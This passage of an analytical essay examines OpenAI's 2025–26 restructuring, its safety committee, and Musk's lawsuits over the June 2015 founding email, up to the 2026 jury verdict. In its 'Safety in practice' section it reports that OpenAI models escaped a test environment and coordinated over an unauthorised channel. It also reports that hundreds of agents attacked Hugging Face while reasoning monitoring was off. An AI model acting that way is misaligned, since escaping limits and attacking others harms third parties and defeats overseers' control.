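OpenAI's first defence is that it needs to raise money. Altman said in October 2025 that a stock market listing was the most likely path "given the capital needs that we'll have" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure. OpenAI's second defence is that the nonprofit remains in charge and is now rich. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks. He argued that the better the company does, the more money the Foundation will have.

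OpenAI's need for capital is hard to dispute, and Musk himself insisted on it in 2018. It is less clear that OpenAI had to remove the profit caps to get it. Lovely points out that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, which counts against the lawyers' claim. But at least one very large investor evidently cared about the structure, since the Japanese investor SoftBank, which put in $30 billion, had the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

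Former staff joined nonprofits and academics in opposing the original plan, and the critics kept objecting after OpenAI changed it. The capped-profit company's operating agreement required managers to always put the mission ahead of profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have to balance the two, and Lovely found no case of a Delaware court holding a PBC liable for neglecting its public purpose. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain told Lovely that the change would move enforcement of the mission from public officials to "self interested shareholders". The coalition had identified six safeguards in the old structure and thought the May 2025 plan abolished one, the profit caps, and put the other five at risk.

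The attorneys general partly answered this in October. The mission still takes priority over profit on safety matters, which Not For Private Gain regards as the most important concession the attorneys general won. On other matters, the critics seem right that the duty is weaker.

Removing the caps involved a trade-off. In the example above, the investor with the $3 billion stake now keeps all of it. In return, the Foundation has a large stake immediately instead of waiting for investors to reach their limits, which might never have happened. If OpenAI does moderately well, the Foundation is probably better off than it would have been under the caps. In the case Altman worried about in 2015, where OpenAI builds AGI and becomes worth far more than any company today, the caps would have sent most of the excess to the nonprofit. Investors would now keep much of it, even after the warrant.

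The Foundation's independence is also in doubt. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters (2025) asked about safeguards for that independence. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence of any staff assigned to oversee the company. OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only the Foundation, with about a month left to do so. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is odd because a committee of the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

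### Safety in practice

That committee closely resembles the Safety Board that Altman suggested in October 2015 as a "second key" for dangerous releases. OpenAI left the idea out of its first bylaws, but it is now one of the conditions on which two states let the company restructure. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had held up other models by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened, or how it defines "safety and security".

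The most serious failure so far happened before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The system that monitors the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

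Safety does not seem to have been a first-class requirement in those tests, because engineers did not build in the monitoring from the start. Requiring a second party to approve releases could not have helped. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs.

OpenAI became more cautious afterwards. In August it judged that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of ability in cyber operations, and it paused many training and testing runs until they met stricter security requirements. This is the best evidence that the safety term has some effect, because OpenAI slowed work on a major model while it was preparing to go public. But the pause was only partial, and by September OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and planned to release Astra "soon". Not For Private Gain also objects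 to the timing. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for critical models to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, before any model reached that level. It had not updated the framework since April 2025, and it promised to do so only after the Hugging Face attack.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. The June email included no outside check, although Altman had called for outside review three months earlier. It is less clear how far OpenAI has committed to such reviews. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing. California can fine OpenAI for breaching a narrower framework from May 2026, but in that one OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

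Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over what he called deceptive practices and harms to Floridians. Not For Private Gain lists the suit among those alleging that OpenAI does too little to protect minors. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Florida's claims are unproven, and the harms they describe are much less severe than the human extinction that worried Altman in 2015. But OpenAI promised California that it would keep working to reduce the risks to teenagers, so a ruling against it could also raise doubts about whether it has kept to the terms of its restructuring.

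## The email as evidence in Musk's lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

Musk's lawyers made the June email public on 29 February 2024, when they sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a San Francisco state court and attached it to the complaint. The names of Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were blacked out, and some published versions omitted them. In The Decoder's transcript, for example, the omission leaves only "you, and me" as members of the five-person board Altman proposes.

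Musk's later federal filings give all five names. At trial, the email became Exhibit No. 5, and The Verge lists it among the documents released on 29 April 2026, in the trial's first week.

OpenAI left this email out of both collections of the founders' emails it published in 2024. The timeline in its December post starts in November 2015, with Musk questioning the nonprofit structure. If it had started in June, it would have first shown him accepting that a foundation would own the technology. OpenAI did, however, quote the email's phrase about individual empowerment in its counterclaims.

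### The Founding Agreement

In the state complaint, Musk claimed that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" with two terms. The lab would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity rather than for a company's shareholders. It would also be open-source, subject only to safety concerns, and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons.

No single document contains this agreement. Musk's lawyers said the certificate of incorporation and "numerous written communications" recorded it, but in the contract claim they quoted only the certificate and the June email. The email was therefore their main evidence that Altman had personally agreed to anything.

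Musk's case is strongest if the email is read together with what followed. In June 2015 Altman told him in writing what the lab was for and who would own its technology, and Musk agreed. That December a lawyer set up a charity whose property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, as one would expect if both men had meant what they wrote. Musk then helped to recruit the staff and gave more than $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, more than any other donor in either year. When the founders fell out over a for-profit in 2017, he refused to keep paying without a firm commitment, and Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The complaint compares OpenAI to a charity for the Amazon rainforest that uses its donations to start a logging company. The email's informality does not defeat Musk's argument, because people can make binding agreements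 by email.

The argument by Musk's lawyers that the email recorded an agreement is much stronger for the nonprofit term than for the open-source term. The complaint quotes Altman's sentences on the mission, safety and ownership, but omits the one in which he proposed "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. That proposal left the question undecided, which contradicts the open-source half of the claimed agreement. The lawyers did not hide the sentence from the court, since they attached the email.

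OpenAI replied a week later with its *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which asked for a judge who specialised in complicated cases. Its lawyers called the Founding Agreement "a fiction" and wrote that the certificate and emails "on their face show no promises to Musk". They added that Musk did not allege that he had made his early donations conditional on a specific business plan.

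They also said the evidence would show that Musk had supported a for-profit under his own control. He had registered a public benefit corporation for that purpose in September 2017. This makes it harder to believe that the nonprofit form was essential to him, but it does not show that there was no agreement. Musk could have agreed to a nonprofit and later proposed changing the terms, and proposing a for-profit under his own control did not mean he consented to one controlled by someone else.

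### The email as a contract

A contract requires the parties to agree on terms definite enough for a court to enforce. It also requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it gets. Suppose a donor writes, "I will give the lab $5 million a year if it never sells its software", and the director replies, "We accept." Each promise depends on the other, and a judge could easily tell whether the lab had sold any software.

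The June email falls well short of this. Altman used the language of a plan, writing about what "would" happen and what he would "propose". There was also no exchange, because Altman had not asked for money and Musk's reply did not commit Musk to anything specific.

The terms are also too vague. A judge asked to enforce "for the good of the world" would have to decide what it meant, and Altman expected that to be hard, since he wanted five people to settle the doubtful cases. Musk asked the state court to rule that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. The June email would not have helped the judge decide this, because it did not define "general AI".

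The email also did not include two of the supposed parties to the agreement, Brockman and OpenAI, Inc. Altman approached Brockman only afterwards, according to the complaint, and OpenAI, Inc. did not exist until December 2015. A new corporation can take on an agreement that its founders made earlier, but Musk would have had to show that OpenAI, Inc. had done so.

Treating the founders' emails as binding would also have been awkward for Musk. In its counterclaims, OpenAI describes his November 2015 promise to cover any shortfall in donations as a pledge of $1 billion, of which he gave only a small fraction. If Altman's "would" and "I'd propose" were binding, Musk's much plainer promise presumably would be too.

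Musk's second claim in the state suit, promissory estoppel, avoided one of these problems because it does not require an exchange. Under this doctrine, a court can enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. But Musk still needed a clear promise. His large donations also began in 2016, after OpenAI had a certificate of incorporation and a public announcement, so they are hard to attribute to the June email in particular.

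Musk withdrew the state suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August, in which the Founding Agreement was much less prominent. OpenAI's lawyers described the agreement as "now lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint", Fortune (2024) reported.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, one the parties had put into words, because his allegations did not support a valid claim even if they were true. This is the closest any court has come to ruling on the email as a contract. She let him pursue a claim based on an implied contract, which a court infers from how people behaved, but he dropped it on 9 October 2025. He kept a claim for unjust enrichment, arguing that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

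### The move to a charitable trust

By then Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. This suited him better because a trust does not require a bargain. Whoever receives property given for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. The certificate already stated a purpose in formal language, so Musk depended less on the emails. A trust might also have stopped OpenAI's conversion, which was what he most wanted. According to Fortune (2025), the judge strongly indicated in March 2025 that she would be inclined to block the conversion if his gifts had created a trust.

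But not every gift to a charity creates a trust that the donor can enforce. Suppose Clara gives a hospital $1 million with a letter saying it is for the children's ward, and David gives $1 million with no letter. The hospital must spend both gifts on its charitable work, but only Clara has restricted hers to a specific purpose.

OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, that Musk was in David's position. Its lawyers relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, under which a gift for a charity's general purposes is charitable but does not create a trust in the relevant sense. Musk had access to OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts, which reported no restricted gifts, and he did not object. His lawyers could point only to restrictions in the certificate, the charter and other public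 documents, which applied to everyone's donations.

Musk did make one gift that resembled Clara's. He gave OpenAI some Tesla cars for four employees he named, and OpenAI passed the cars on to them.

The June email proposed that the foundation would own the technology, a term more specific than anything in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. If Musk had sent his first donation with a note saying it was for the lab described in that email, he would have had a reasonable argument for a trust with that restriction. OpenAI said there was no evidence that he had tried to attach any restriction to his money.

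The email could not have created a trust by itself, because a trust needs property. In June 2015 Musk had neither given nor offered any, and the technology the email mentions did not exist yet. Musk also counted his time, advice and reputation among his contributions, but OpenAI's lawyers cited California authority that knowledge, skill and labour are not property that anyone can hold in trust. So the email could at most be background evidence of what Musk thought he was paying for when he later gave money, and by then the founders had changed several parts of the plan.

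How Musk paid was also a problem. OpenAI said he had made no cash donations to it directly. His money went through YC, which accepted tax-deductible gifts on OpenAI's behalf, and through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund gives the donor an immediate tax deduction, but the fund then owns the money and does not have to follow the donor's advice about where to send it. OpenAI argued that if anyone had created a trust, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.

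This objection is technical but not frivolous, since Musk got his tax deduction by giving up control of the money. But accepting it would have an odd result, because nobody at OpenAI can have doubted whose money it was, and many wealthy people give in this way.

Finally, OpenAI argued that Musk was the wrong person to enforce a charitable trust, even if one existed. State attorneys general normally enforce such trusts. OpenAI said that in California a donor can do so only if he kept a right to get the property back, and Musk had said he kept none. He had also applied unsuccessfully for permission to sue on the state's behalf.

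### The rulings before the trial

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", which was not enough for a preliminary injunction because a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win. But she did not rule out a trust. She offered an expedited trial and accepted for the time being that Musk could sue as the person who had created the trust.

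Musk also claimed fraud, saying that Altman and Brockman had deceived him in September 2017 by assuring him that they wanted to stay with the nonprofit. The judge later said it was also a toss-up whether these assurances were "legally binding promises". OpenAI called them "expressions of present feeling". The June 2015 email is presumably weaker evidence of a promise, because nobody had demanded a commitment before Altman wrote it, as Musk had in 2017.

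In January 2026 the judge refused OpenAI's request for summary judgment. A court grants summary judgment only if the important facts are not genuinely in dispute, so her refusal meant that Musk had enough evidence for a trial, not that she thought he would win.

### The trial and the time limit

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came without conditions (The Decoder, 2026). Witnesses repeatedly criticised both men's management and trustworthiness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, and she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the company's executives. It is unclear what, if anything, either man said about the June email on the stand.

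On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late on both remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They deliberated for less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

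The cutoff was 5 August 2021, three years before Musk filed the federal suit. In general the clock starts when a plaintiff learns enough to make a reasonable person suspicious, even if he does not yet know the whole story. (OpenAI had argued for a limit of only two years on one version of the unjust enrichment claim, which would have moved that cutoff to August 2022.)

Musk knew a good deal before the August 2021 cutoff. Altman sent him the capped-profit company's terms in 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk asked him to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the company. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment became public in July 2019, and in 2020 Musk criticised OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft. Counting the state suit would have helped him little, because it would have moved the cutoff back only to February 2021.

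Musk's state complaint alleged that the breach came in 2023, when OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret and Altman returned with a new board. It accepted that OpenAI had originally set up the for-profit arm to fund the nonprofit's mission, in line with the Founding Agreement.

If Altman had promised that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm, OpenAI openly broke that promise in 2019, and Musk sued too late. If he had promised only that the for-profit arm would not take over the charity, the breach might date from 2023 and the claim might be in time. But the June email would not have helped Musk prove this narrower promise, because it contains nothing about how large or independent a for-profit arm could become.

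OpenAI had not always relied mainly on the time limit. Its October 2025 motion raised the time limit against the fraud and unjust enrichment claims, but opposed the trust claim only by arguing that no enforceable trust existed and that Musk had no right to sue over one. If the judge had accepted either argument, the court would have ruled on the substance of his gifts. Because the jury decided only the question of timing, nobody decided whether Musk's donations created a trust or whether Altman's emails had promised him anything.

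Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he complained that the judge and jury had ruled only "on a calendar technicality". He is right that they did not decide the merits, but time limits exist partly because memories fade, and much of this case depended on what a few people had meant in 2015 and 2017. As of early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact supported by substantial evidence. If the Ninth Circuit did so, it would probably send the case back to Oakland, where Musk would still have to prove that a trust existed.
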